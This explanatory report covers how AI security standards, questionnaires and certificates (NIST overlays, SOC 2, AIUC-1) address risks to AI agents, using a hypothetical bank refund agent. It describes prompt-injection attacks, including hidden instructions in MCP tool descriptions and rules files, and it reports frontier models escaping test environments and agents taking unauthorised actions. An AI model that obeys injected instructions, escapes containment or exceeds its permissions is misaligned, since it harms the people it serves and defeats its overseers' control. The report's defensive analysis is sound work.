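| Assumption | The AI system may share the organisation's existing system for managing identities and access |
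| Who and what it covers | Users, services, models and data pipelines, including AI agents |
| What to consider | Separate identities for training, running and monitoring the model |
| Limits on service accounts | Only specific datasets, model files and computing resources |
| Related attacks | Model poisoning and data poisoning |

Suppose the résumé-screening company trains a new model each month. Under the ordinary control, it might give its whole data science team one account with access to everything. Under the adapted control, it would give the training program its own account, which can read past applications but cannot change the model already in use. An attacker who takes over that account could still poison the next model, but not change the one in use. An assessor can check this by listing the accounts and their permissions.

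The outline adapts 11 controls without rewriting any of their requirements. In ten, NIST changes only the explanatory text. In the eleventh, on scanning for weaknesses, it also fills in a value that the catalogue leaves open, telling organisations to scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model, and at intervals based on risk. However, six of the 11 controls are not in the moderate set, so an organisation that adopted the overlay would have new work to do, such as preventing the theft of information about its models.

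One entry, on detecting unauthorised commands, shows why the other overlays will need separate work. NIST suggests checking incoming data "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". That may be reasonable for a system that reads sensor data, but it would be poor advice for a language model, which cannot reliably tell instructions from data. NIST would have to drop or rewrite the comparison in its overlay for generative AI.

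The bank would need the overlay for agents, which NIST plans to publish last. Until it is published, the bank can only guess how NIST will adapt AC-06. A sensible guess is that the refund agent gets its own identity, reads only the email and payment record for the case it is handling, and cannot change its own refund limit.

### The missed dates

NIST set up the project in July 2025 and published a concept paper on 14 August. It initially aimed to issue the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began on 1 October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved this target to the third fiscal quarter, April to June 2026. It planned to release further drafts through 2026 and 2027 and to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources".

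On 2 December 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed no public draft of any overlay. NIST was by then five months past its second target and, if "early" meant the first quarter, 11 months past its first. The page's three dated notices announce the concept paper, the outline and, on 20 October, the change of name from COSAiS to COSIS.

| Step | Target | What had happened by 2 December 2026 |
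|---|---|---|
| Concept paper | – | Published 14 August 2025 |
| Outline of the first overlay | – | Published January 2026 |
| First public draft | Early fiscal 2026, then by 30 June 2026 | None listed |
| Drafts of the other overlays | During 2026 and 2027 | None listed |
| All overlays final | 2027 | – |

NIST does not need a vote among countries, so the slow consensus of the ISO committees cannot explain this delay. NIST may have had too few people working on the overlay for agents. It may also be waiting for other documents, since the outline identifies attacks by their numbers in the March 2025 taxonomy, which NIST is now revising to cover agents. If NIST finished the overlay before the new list of attacks was stable, it might have to match the controls to the attacks twice.

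NIST is also working on how agents identify themselves and get permission to act. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second post in a series on the subject. This matters for least privilege because a company can't limit an agent's access until it can tell the agent apart from the employee it works for.

### Voluntary guidance within months

NIST can publish much faster when it isn't writing a standard. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). In October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices in response to such incidents.

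NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies think companies using such agents may also find it helpful. It covers incidents from preparation to public reporting. Before a test, a company should limit the agent to the systems it needs, allow connections only to approved addresses where possible, and send that traffic through a monitored gateway. The company should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in its security. If something goes wrong, the company needs to be able to stop the agent quickly, and it should check and strengthen its containment before restarting.

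Several of these practices are as specific as anything in ETSI's standard. For example, an assessor could check whether a list of approved addresses exists and try to connect to an address that isn't on it. The agencies also encourage companies to work with independent auditors and evaluators. But the practices are voluntary, and they come with no certificate or pass mark.

They also leave out the bank's main worry, that a hostile email could persuade its refund agent to send money. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. They count a payment prompted by the email as an instructed action, so it is not primarily a control incident. A refund the agent decided to send on its own would be one if it broke the operator's rules. Limiting the agent's access would reduce the damage in both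 cases.

The agencies saved time by building on existing NIST documents, including SP 800-61, its guide to responding to security incidents. Updating SP 800-61 itself is taking longer. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants, and published its report on 2 November. The report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists the update among "key areas for future work". The voluntary practices came out before NIST had published the findings of the workshop that will inform the more permanent guide.

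Three agencies with a recent and embarrassing problem produced specific advice in a few months, which suggests that formal bodies aren't inherently slow. But they did so by addressing a narrow audience and leaving the advice voluntary, and neither is possible for a standard that many kinds of company must meet.

### Measuring the lag for three risks

Prompt injection has the longest record. The programmer Simon Willison named it in September 2022, after others had shown that a user could make a model ignore its developer's instructions. In April 2023, Nvidia released NeMo Guardrails, open-source software for controlling a language model's inputs and outputs. That August, OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common flaws in web software, put prompt injection first in its top ten risks for applications built on language models. Later that year, MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs research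 centres for the government, added the attack to ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is a common way of connecting agents to outside tools and data. Suppose the bank's agent uses MCP to reach a currency converter. The converter's server sends the agent a description of the converter, and the model reads it much as it reads an email. Whoever controls the server can hide an instruction in the description, such as to include the customer's account number with every request. The security company Invariant Labs described this attack in April 2025 and released a scanner for it the same month.

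Coding agents read and change a software project's files, and often run commands. In March 2025 the company Pillar Security showed that invisible characters in a project's rules file could make two popular coding assistants add malicious code. In April OpenAI released a coding agent that could run commands inside a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections those commands can reach. OWASP published a top ten list of security risks for agents in December 2025, covering malicious tools and unexpected code execution.

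The table below uses these dates and the formal documents described above. The figures in brackets are months since the public description.

| Stage | Prompt injection | Connections through MCP | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public description | September 2022 | April 2025 | March 2025 |
| Early tool | April 2023 (7) | April 2025 (under 1) | April 2025 (1) |
| Community list | August 2023 (11) | December 2025 (8) | December 2025 (9) |
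| Formal draft | No later than January 2024 (16) | November 2026 (19), on agents in general | November 2026 (20), on agents in general |
| Final formal text | January 2024 (16) | Not reached after 20 months | Not reached after 21 months |

NIST's final taxonomy covered prompt injection nine months after the early tool appeared, but it describes the attack and possible defences without requiring anything. ETSI's first requirements came 24 months after the same tool, and ISO's guidance came 42 months after it. Buyers who want a checkable requirement have therefore waited much longer than those who want an explanation of the problem.

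Some of the starting dates are also debatable. In February 2023, before coding agents were common, Kai Greshake and colleagues used hidden instructions to attack code-completion tools. Counting from then, the draft on agents took 45 months instead of 20. NIST's taxonomy of March 2025 had a short section on agents, but NIST finished it at about the time of Pillar Security's demonstration and before Invariant Labs described its attack, so it can hardly count as a response to either.

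The lag is much shorter if general rules count. ETSI requires developers to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and to assess the risk. This applies to an MCP connection even though the standard never mentions MCP. By this measure, a final formal text arrived in December 2025, eight months after the first tool and in the same month as OWASP's list. General rules can cover a new risk before anyone has thought of it, but this one gives assessors no guidance on checking the descriptions that tools send, which is where the attack happens.

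It is too early to say that standards for agents are slower than those for prompt injection. Twenty months after it was named, prompt injection had a taxonomy but no requirements from ETSI either. ETSI took 31 months. If NIST finishes its overlay for agents in December 2027, the last month of its planned year, it will have taken 32 months from when the MCP attack was described. That looks optimistic, since NIST has already missed earlier dates.

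So far the AI intervals are three years or less, compared with three to ten years for earlier security practices. This comparison understates the AI intervals because the slowest cases haven't finished. AI tools also change faster than payment systems did, so a two-year wait may span several product generations.

Formal standards draw on the earlier work. ETSI cites the AI Exchange, another OWASP project, under ten of its 13 principles. It cites MITRE ATLAS under five and Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails under four. The citations don't show how much ETSI took from each source.

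### Can buyers compare the tools?

Arriving before the standards would be less of an advantage for the tools if nobody could tell which ones work. In an invented example, the bank is choosing between two filters for its agent's mail. The agent receives 10,000 emails a day, ten of which are attacks.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks blocked | 95% | 99% |
| Share of genuine emails blocked | 0.1% | 2% |
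| Attacks that get through | One every two days | One every ten days |
| Genuine emails blocked each day | About 10 | About 200 |

A vendor that advertises only the first row will make Filter B look better. A bank that caps refunds at $100 might still prefer Filter A, because one extra bad refund every few days could cost less than angering 190 more customers a day. The bank needs both error rates, measured on the same emails, to choose between the filters.

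Even the 99% may mean little. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers may do better because they learn from their failures.

Scanners are harder to compare than filters. If one finds 30 weaknesses in the bank's agent and another finds three, the first may have better attacks or may be counting the same flaw several times. A fair test would run both against systems whose flaws the testers already know. The software from the public competition lets testers attack agents in a shared setting, but the researchers built it to study models and attacks rather than to compare scanners.

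NSS Labs, a company that tests security products, has published a method for comparing products that protect AI systems. It covers prompt injection, harmful output, attempts to evade the product and control over the tools an agent calls. It also covers performance under stress and the quality of the records a product keeps. The company promised reports on individual products once testing finished. If it publishes the results in full, buyers could compare products tested under the same conditions, which vendors' own figures rarely allow.

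NSS Labs sells product tests, so it has an obvious interest in arguing that buyers need independent ones. It says, plausibly, that most companies are making important decisions about AI security without a reliable way to evaluate the products. It developed its method with "the major players" among the vendors. Their help probably made the tests more realistic, since they know how customers use the products, but it also gave them a chance to steer the method towards attacks their products already block. Buyers should look for the full list of attacks, the rate of false alarms and any products that vendors withdrew from the tests before publication.

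NSS Labs' method is still not a formal standard, and a good score for the filter would not show that the bank's agent is secure, because the filter is only one part of the system. For example, the bank could buy the best filter and still let the agent make unlimited refunds.

Any score also needs a date, because AI systems keep changing. ETSI (2026) calls traditional point-in-time audits "no longer sufficient" for such systems, and in January it published TS 104 008, a method for automated, continuing checks on whether a system still meets its requirements. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, supporting continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems' security. A buyer that accepts this reasoning would ask for a feed of recent test results as well as an annual report, and would need a common test method to interpret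 them.

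## What do buyers ask AI vendors to prove today?

A large company buying an AI product tends to start by asking for the same proof it asks of any software vendor, usually a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. It then adds questions about the AI, most of which the vendor answers itself, and sometimes asks for test results. Buyers ask for more proof than they did a few years ago, but their questions vary and they haven't agreed on what proof to require.

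### Reviewing the refund agent

Suppose the bank is close to buying its refund agent. Its security team asks for the vendor's SOC 2 report and checks whether the report covers the agent. If the report covers January to December 2025 and the agent went on sale in March 2026, the auditor never examined it. An ISO 27001 certificate can have the same gap, and it gives far less detail about what the certifier tested. In *The 80-Question Wall*, a blog post about selling AI to large companies, Pan says SOC 2 is a prerequisite at most of them but is no longer enough.

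The team then sends its AI questions. The ACLU (2025), an American civil liberties organisation, asks vendors to mark each item on its generative AI form "yes", "no" or "not applicable", describe the control, and "indicate what evidence exists". Vendors assess their own controls, so the completed form is a declaration unless the buyer examines the evidence.

Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) gives examples of weak and strong answers beside its questions. One question is about the "foreseeable risks or harms" the service could cause. In the weak example, the respondent begins by calling the risk minimal because staff have to check the output. For the bank's agent, that answer would be wrong as well as vague, since nobody checks its ordinary refunds. In a strong answer to another question, the respondent states that it applied NIST's AI Risk Management Framework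 and attached a report. This is easier to verify, but such a report may not mention hostile emails.

Other published questions cover topics from the model's origin to the vendor's paperwork. The University of Victoria's *Questions for PIAs involving AI* supports privacy reviews at a Canadian university, and ProcessUnity sells software for assessing suppliers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) is a form any vendor can use to assess itself. The table pairs some questions from these sources, and two of Pan's, with evidence that would answer them.

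| Question | Evidence that would answer it | What the bank still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model "based on a public model"? (University of Victoria) | The model's name and version, and the contract with its provider | How the model behaves inside this agent |
| Is there a process to "log all AI model versions"? (ProcessUnity) | The log, with approvals and test results for recent changes | Whether the tests were hard enough |
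| "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" (Cloud Security Alliance) | Dated records of the last review | Whether staff follow the policies |
| Who can read logged prompts, and how long does the vendor keep them? (Pan) | The list of people with access, the retention setting and a failed search for an expired prompt | Whether the model's provider keeps its own copy |
| What share of prompt injections does the product resist? (Pan) | The attacks, the number of attempts, the model version and every result | How it would handle a new attack |

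Only the last question directly concerns the bank's main worry, and vendors can make their answers look better than they are. In Pan's example of a good answer, a vendor reports blocking 94.2% of the attacks in a test set based on OWASP's list, and gives the model version and the date. At that rate, 29 of 500 attacks would get through. But OWASP's list describes types of risk and doesn't supply a fixed set of attacks, so another vendor could choose easier ones and report 99%. The bank would need to see both sets of attacks to know which agent was safer. Pan says buyers are only "starting to ask" for such figures.

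Contract terms come last and partly depend on the vendor's answers. The Association of Corporate Counsel's *Vendor Due Diligence Questionnaire* (2024), a template from a body of in-house lawyers, helps the customer decide which terms its contract must include. It supplements the ordinary purchasing process. The bank might require the vendor to keep the $100 refund cap, give notice before changing the model, and never train on customers' emails. The bank has a claim against the vendor if the vendor breaks these promises, but they don't prove that the agent is secure.

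### The standard questionnaires, and who answers them

Many buyers use a shared questionnaire to avoid writing their own. The Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) questionnaire, from the membership organisation Shared Assessments, is one of the best known. The 2024 edition, released about a year after ChatGPT, added a section on AI, according to Mitratech's *SIG 2024*. Shared Assessments' *SIG EV Questionnaire* now lists AI as one of 21 subjects in the online version, which costs a company $7,000 a year.

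The SIG comes in several lengths. Wolfia's *What Is a SIG Questionnaire?* (2026) counts 627 questions in the "Core" version and 128 in "Lite". State of AI, an anonymous website, gives 1,936 for the longest version. These totals cover all 21 subjects, and most of the questions would apply equally to a payroll service.

The SIG's AI content mostly follows formal documents. The 2024 edition drew on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which was then less than a year old. Shared Assessments' *Coming Soon* announced a link to ISO 42001 for the edition of 19 September 2025, 21 months after ISO published that standard. It says the link will help buyers judge whether suppliers' AI practices are fair, transparent and accountable. Those are reasonable things to ask about, but they have little to do with prompt injection. The frameworks listed on the SIG's page include neither OWASP's list of risks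 for language models nor ETSI's AI security standard.

The Cloud Security Alliance built its questionnaire on its own catalogue, the AI Controls Matrix. The first version, from July 2025, had 243 controls in 18 areas, one of which was model security. AI-CAIQ turns the controls into questions and leaves space for the vendor to justify its answers. Pan counts 47 AI-specific questions in it, close to the number of controls the Alliance added to its older 197-control cloud catalogue, but a vendor that completes the whole form must answer a few hundred questions. The Alliance revises the form quickly. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.0.2* (2025) came out in October 2025, and version 1.1 followed eight months later.

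Vendors can publish their answers through the Alliance's STAR for AI programme, which opened in October 2025. The first level doesn't require anyone outside the company to check the answers. The second level also requires an ISO 42001 certificate, so an outside certifier has examined how the company manages AI, though not necessarily each answer.

HITRUST, an American certification organisation that began in healthcare, goes further. In late 2024 it introduced an AI security certification that adds as many as 44 requirements to one of its ordinary security assessments. The vendor scores itself, an approved outside firm tests the controls, and HITRUST reviews the firm's work before issuing a certificate. HITRUST's separate assessment of AI risk management is broader and focuses less on attacks.

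| Instrument | AI content available since | Size | Who answers | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | Late 2023 | 128 questions (Lite) or 627 (Core), on all subjects | Vendor | Only if the buyer arranges one |
| ProcessUnity's questionnaire | March 2026 | 8 AI controls | Vendor | Only if the buyer arranges one |
| STAR for AI, level 1 | October 2025 | The AI-CAIQ form | Vendor | None required |
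| STAR for AI, level 2 | October 2025 | The form and an ISO 42001 certificate | Vendor | A certifier, for the certificate |
| HITRUST's AI security certification | Late 2024 | Up to 44 requirements, plus an ordinary assessment | Vendor | An approved assessor, then HITRUST |

Of the five, HITRUST's certification is the closest to what the bank wants, because an outsider tests controls specific to AI security. It also takes the most work. A start-up without a HITRUST assessment would also need to complete the ordinary part, even if it already had a SOC 2 report that covered much of the same material.

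### How much AI a SOC 2 report covers

The SOC 2 criteria of 2017 and their 2022 revision predate ChatGPT, and none of the criteria is specifically about AI. Pan concludes that SOC 2 doesn't address behaviour under prompt injection. That is true of the text but not necessarily of every report, because the criteria on access, changes, monitoring and vendors are broad enough for an auditor to test much of an AI system.

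Auditors decide how much to test mostly by judgement. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, a notice for a training session, says auditors need to understand when AI is relevant to an examination. It lists the vendor's description of its system, its risk assessment, the reliability of its models and the audit team's skills among the things to consider. The team's skills matter because an auditor who has never seen a prompt injection is unlikely to design a useful test for one.

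Suppose two vendors sell similar refund agents and hire different auditors, who work as follows.

| Subject of the criteria | Tests at the first vendor | Tests at the second vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Which accounts and payment functions the agent can reach | Which employees can log in |
| Changes | Approvals for new code, models and system prompts | Approvals for new code |
| Monitoring | Whether staff review unusual refunds | Whether staff respond to server alerts |
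| Vendors | The security reports of the cloud host and the model's provider | The security report of the cloud host |

Both vendors could receive clean opinions. The first report would help the bank a good deal, but the bank would learn little about the agent from the second. If they are Type 2 reports, the bank can see the difference in the lists of tests, but a purchasing manager who only checks that each vendor has a report will treat them as equal.

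The usefulness of a SOC 2 report also depends on how specific the promises in the vendor's standard terms are. An auditor can test a promise that the agent will never pay more than $100 without approval much more easily than a promise of "industry-leading AI safety". A buyer that wants a more useful report next year could therefore start by asking for more specific promises in those terms.

### The proposed SOC 2 criteria

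In late October 2026, AICPA proposed the first substantial rewrite of its SOC 2 criteria since 2017. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the draft's new points of focus include prompt manipulation, data poisoning, training data, the monitoring of models and automated decisions.

*The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the most detail. Fitzgerald works for Secureframe, which profits from SOC 2, but her account is specific enough to check against the draft. She reports that the total number of criteria would fall from 61 to 50, and the common criteria, which cover security, would fall from 33 to 20. One analysis she cites found AI language in 17 of the 50, including 12 of the 20 common criteria.

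Some of the draft's changes would help with the two refund agents. It adds a point of focus on prompt injection under one of the access criteria. Another point of focus covers how a company evaluates outside components, including AI models and plugins, which would make it harder for the second auditor to ignore the model's provider. The draft also expands change management from one criterion to three. It drops an existing point of focus on insurance, even as insurers are taking more interest in AI.

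The AI language appears only in the points of focus, which would remain suggestions. One auditor could address the point on prompt injection by running attacks, while another could confirm that the vendor has a filter. According to the draft, guidance on applying the criteria to AI is still in development.

*AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports on a companion draft about how vendors describe their systems. The draft could matter as much to the bank as the criteria do, because if a vendor's description omits the agent, the rest of the report is nearly irrelevant to that agent.

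If AICPA approves the criteria, they will apply to examinations that begin on or after 31 December 2027, though vendors and auditors may adopt them earlier. Fitzgerald warns that firms may interpret this date differently when a Type 2 period spans it. An examination covering the first six months of 2028 would probably produce a report in the second half of that year.

AICPA has been slow to address prompt injection, given that its standard's main strength is closeness to the market. It proposed its points on prompt manipulation 49 months after the attack was named, in the same month that ISO and IEC published their finished guidance on it. ETSI finished its first requirements in less time than AICPA took to draft this suggestion. AICPA's new criteria would take effect 63 months after the attack was named.

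### A separate revision of the accountants' rules

AICPA is also revising its attestation standards, and the two projects are easy to confuse. The SOC 2 criteria set out what a vendor's controls should achieve, while the attestation standards govern how an accountant conducts and reports on an examination of any subject.

| | SOC 2 criteria | Attestation standards |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | October 2026 | February and March 2026 |
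| Comments close | 15 January 2027 | 30 June 2026 |
| Expected adoption | 2027 | 2027 |
| Applies to examinations beginning on or after | 31 December 2027 | 15 June 2029 |

AICPA (2026) says accountants now get requests for assurance on subjects such as sustainability, digital assets and cybersecurity, but its announcement doesn't mention AI. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* also links the revision of the attestation standards to growing demand for new kinds of attestation. *AICPA Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates to Attestation Standards* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the drafts would replace the general standard and those on examinations and reviews, and add two sections on sustainability reports.

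The 2029 date is therefore a poor guide to when SOC 2 will be updated for AI. An examination that starts in March 2028 would normally use the new criteria under the old attestation standards. The bank will notice the change in criteria much more than the change in attestation standards, because the criteria affect what the auditor looks for.

### How common are AI-specific demands?

Nobody seems to have measured well what buyers ask AI vendors to prove. The most relevant figure comes from a September 2025 survey of 136 organisations by Ethisphere, which assesses corporate ethics, and two partners. State of AI's *Enterprise AI Due Diligence* reports that 15% of the organisations, or about 20, included AI clauses in their vendor codes of conduct. Only 14% had audited at least half of their vendors.

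The survey covered ethics and compliance teams, so it doesn't show that only 15% of buyers ask about AI. A security team can send an AI questionnaire without anyone changing the code of conduct, and an AI clause in that code could be about bias or copyright instead of security. State of AI nevertheless says that 85% of the teams lack adequate AI safeguards, and predicts that the 15% will rise to 70% by 2027 and that those teams will require evidence. The survey is too weak to support either statement.

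Pan's figures are no more reliable. Pan says that AI reviews take four to eight weeks longer than other security reviews and that about 75% of vendors miss or delay at least one answer, but gives no source for either number. Mitratech, which sells software that includes the SIG, says in *SIG 2026* that AI due diligence is "now mandatory". It argues that because the questions now exist, a company that doesn't ask them may appear negligent. That could persuade a cautious risk manager, but it doesn't create a legal duty.

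The forms from Purdue, the ACLU and the University of Victoria are better evidence that buyers ask about AI, because none of these organizations is selling a compliance product, but they are weak evidence of how many buyers ask. Universities and nonprofits are also more likely than banks to publish their forms, and many of the questions on these three are about privacy and ethics.

Microsoft, one of the clearer examples among large companies, has included AI in its data protection requirements for suppliers since late 2024, and suppliers can use an ISO 42001 certificate as evidence. Microsoft has thousands of suppliers, so its terms could matter more than a hundred university forms. A useful study would take a random sample of software contracts from each year since 2022 and count how many required AI test results, an AI certificate, or only answers to questions. It would also record whether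 the buyer ever rejected a vendor for failing to provide what it required.

### One proof or several?

For now, buyers are adding to the list of documents they request from vendors. Pan describes a package of a SOC 2 Type 2 report, a statement of alignment with ISO 42001, answers to the Cloud Security Alliance's questions and a public page of supporting documents. None of these replaces another. The statement of alignment is weaker than an ISO 42001 certificate because the vendor can write it without an assessor.

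There is more agreement about which documents to cite. The SIG refers to ISO 42001, STAR for AI requires an ISO 42001 certificate at its second level, and Microsoft accepts one. ISO 42001 is therefore the closest thing to a common AI credential, though it wouldn't help the bank tell which agent resists hostile emails.

The costs don't push vendors towards a single proof as strongly as one might expect. Suppose AI questions cost a vendor $900 in staff time for each of its 40 buyers, or $36,000 a year. A certificate that costs $30,000 and replaces the questions would pay for itself if at least 34 of them accepted it. But if the vendor publishes its answers once and reuses them, the cost might fall to $300 a buyer, or $12,000 in total. The certificate would then lose money even if every buyer accepted it. (All of these figures are invented.)

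This would change if buyers refused to sign without a certificate, but there is little evidence that many yet do so for AI. Buyers also have little reason to shorten their questionnaires, because vendors do most of the work of answering them. A certificate that included attack results would give buyers information a questionnaire can't, and AICPA is piloting one with the company behind AIUC-1. Its full launch is expected in early 2027, according to Journal of Accountancy.

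## Can a private certificate backed by insurance become the baseline for AI agents?

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1 in 2025, hoping it would become the baseline for AI agents as SOC 2 did for cloud software. Certification combines an outside audit with repeated test attacks on the product, and AIUC also sells insurance against the failures of agents it certifies. Auditors and AI companies have adopted AIUC-1 quickly, but there is much less evidence that buyers require it. AIUC's several roles also give it reasons to be lenient as well as strict.

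### What the certificate covers

In July 2026, AIUC sent its full requirements to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. AIUC attached them to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to a consultation on how banks use AI. The 15 July release has 51 requirements in six domains.

| Domain | Requirements | Example |
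|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data away from another |
| Security | 10 | Have outsiders attack the system, including by prompt injection |
| Safety | 12 | Block harmful answers and answers outside the agent's job |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent from taking unauthorised actions through its tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves each kind of change |
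| Society | 2 | Guard against use of the agent for cyberattacks |

Other published counts differ. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 "controls" in the January 2026 version, while Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* mentions more than 50. Both seem to count what AIUC calls requirements. AIUC uses "control" for the smaller measures under each requirement. It has also added and merged requirements since the launch.

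Six of the 51 requirements call for third-party testing at least every three months. Many of the others call for policies, plans and records, which a SOC 2 auditor would find familiar. The two society requirements let a vendor "implement or document" its guardrails, and Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety requirements too. At least five requirements are optional, including one on flagging risky outputs for human review and one on letting users pause or stop the agent, both of which a bank might well consider essential.

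### One requirement, applied to the refund agent

Under requirement D003, vendors must restrict unsafe tool calls. A tool call is an agent's request to another program, such as one to refund $80 to a particular card. AIUC divides the controls under D003 into "shoulds" and "mays". It lists human approval as a "may" and treats it as an optional supplement.

| Control | Status | What it could mean for the refund agent |
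|---|---|---|
| Allow only approved functions and check the values sent to them | Should | The agent can issue refunds but not change a customer's address, and no refund can exceed the original payment |
| Set rate limits and transaction caps | Should | At most $100 a refund and 50 refunds an hour |
| Log and monitor every call | Should | Staff get an alert when refunds suddenly increase |
| Require human approval for sensitive actions | May | A person approves anything unusual |
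| Review how the agent uses its tools | May | The vendor removes functions the agent no longer needs |

This is much closer to the bank's worry than anything in an ordinary SOC 2 report. A cap holds even when a hostile email has fooled the model, because another program enforces it. However, D003 sets no maximum for the cap, so a $10,000 limit would also qualify. The rate limit matters as much as the cap. With a $100 cap and a limit of 50 refunds an hour, an attacker with complete control of the agent could still cost the bank $5,000 an hour without exceeding either limit.

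Requirement D004 says outside experts must test the agent by trying to get it to take unauthorised actions, reach restricted information or make decisions beyond its intended scope. The vendor should then record the results and what it fixed. In AIUC's example of an unauthorised refund, the report on the agent lists the acceptance criteria, the findings, the retest and the remaining risk. The bank then decides whether it can accept that risk.

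Neither D004 nor its controls set a minimum number of attacks or a maximum failure rate. The bank can therefore learn from the certificate that somebody attacked the agent, but it needs the report to find out how well the agent resisted. A count of tests alone, such as KPMG's figure of more than 900, is limited evidence of security. Even if a product withstood 900 independent prompt injections without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about one in 300, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, ten attacks a day would produce about one success a month, or more if attackers learn from their failures.

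### Who audits, who tests and who signs

An audit firm approved by AIUC examines the vendor's controls. AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the auditor's material and issues the certificate. In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, for example, BSI offers only the "Operational Controls Audit", which covers governance, policies and processes. According to Zeltser, vendors have a full audit every year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between audits.

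| Job | AIUC-1 | SOC 2 | ISO 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the requirements | AIUC | AICPA | ISO and IEC |
| Approves the assessors | AIUC | State licensing boards | Accreditation bodies such as ANAB |
| Examines the controls | An approved audit firm | An accounting firm | A certification body |
| Attacks the product | AIUC | Nobody, unless the auditor chooses to | Nobody, unless the certifier chooses to |
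| Issues the result | AIUC | The accounting firm | The certification body |
| Sells insurance on the result | AIUC | Nobody | Nobody |

This division has a clear advantage over SOC 2. A vendor can still choose a lenient auditor for the paperwork, but changing auditors won't make the test attacks easier. The disadvantage is that if AIUC's tests miss a kind of attack, they miss it for every certified agent.

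The quarterly tests also leave gaps. If the refund agent's vendor switches to a new model the day after a test, customers could use that model for almost three months before AIUC attacks it. Another requirement is that the vendor should test such a change itself before release, but the bank would then be relying on the vendor's word. The vendor also chooses what to submit, as with SOC 2. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results and to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

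### Who is asking for it?

Most of the evidence of adoption comes from companies with something to sell. Schellman became the first approved auditor on 3 February (Schellman, 2026). Sensiba later listed itself, Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as auditors. It announced its own full accreditation on 4 November (Sensiba, 2026). AIUC has recruited assessors quickly, largely by using firms that already did SOC 2 or ISO 42001 work. Recruiting them might have taken years if no such profession had existed.

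AI companies have made similar announcements. KPMG named Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the certificate's holders. Fin's agent answers customers' questions, so it has something in common with the bank's. Fieldguide (2026) called itself the first certified AI platform for audit and advisory work, and KPMG was the first of the Big Four accounting firms to be certified. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to be certified. The certificate is probably still uncommon, since so many companies can be the first of their kind to hold it.

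KPMG's certificate also covers less than its announcement might suggest. CFO Dive reports that it applies to aIQ Capture, a voice agent that interviews KPMG's own staff to gather their expertise. KPMG may have learned a lot from the tests, but it uses the tool internally, so no outside buyer had to demand the certificate. A KPMG executive told CFO Dive that certification is "evidence of rigor" and does not eliminate risk.

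The AIUC-1 Consortium is the best sign of interest among buyers. It had more than 60 members when Schellman joined the scheme in February, and more than 250 by KPMG's announcement in August. The members are security executives, many at the large companies that AI vendors want as customers. Some will presumably ask their vendors about a standard they helped to shape. But membership doesn't commit their employers to refuse uncertified agents, and some members may have joined mainly to hear what other companies are doing.

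Start-ups described losing or delaying sales because they had no SOC 2 report. Comparable evidence for AIUC-1 would be a bank's standard contract that requires the certificate, or a vendor's account of a deal that failed without it. Zeltser tells vendors that the clearest reason to get the certificate would be buyers asking for it. He adds that a vendor might benefit from getting it early even without such demand, which suggests that he doesn't think the demand is established.

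### Joining the certificate to SOC 2

AIUC's best chance of reaching ordinary purchasing departments is its partnership with AICPA, announced in October 2026. Bramwell reports that the two organisations describe their "assurance certification" as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the certification as a combination of two existing products, SOC 2 and AIUC-1. The certification's terms could still change during the pilot.

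The phrase "assurance certification" combines assurance and certification, which normally follow different rules. An accounting firm gives its SOC 2 opinion under AICPA's attestation standards, while AIUC issues its certificate under its own rules. There are two plausible ways to combine them, and the choice determines who is responsible for the attack tests.

| | Two documents sold together | One extended SOC 2 report |
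|---|---|---|
| The accountant's opinion covers | The SOC 2 criteria | The SOC 2 criteria and AIUC-1's requirements |
| Rules for the work | AICPA's for the report and AIUC's for the certificate | AICPA's for the whole opinion |
| Responsibility for the attack tests | AIUC | The accountant, who must decide how far to rely on AIUC's results |

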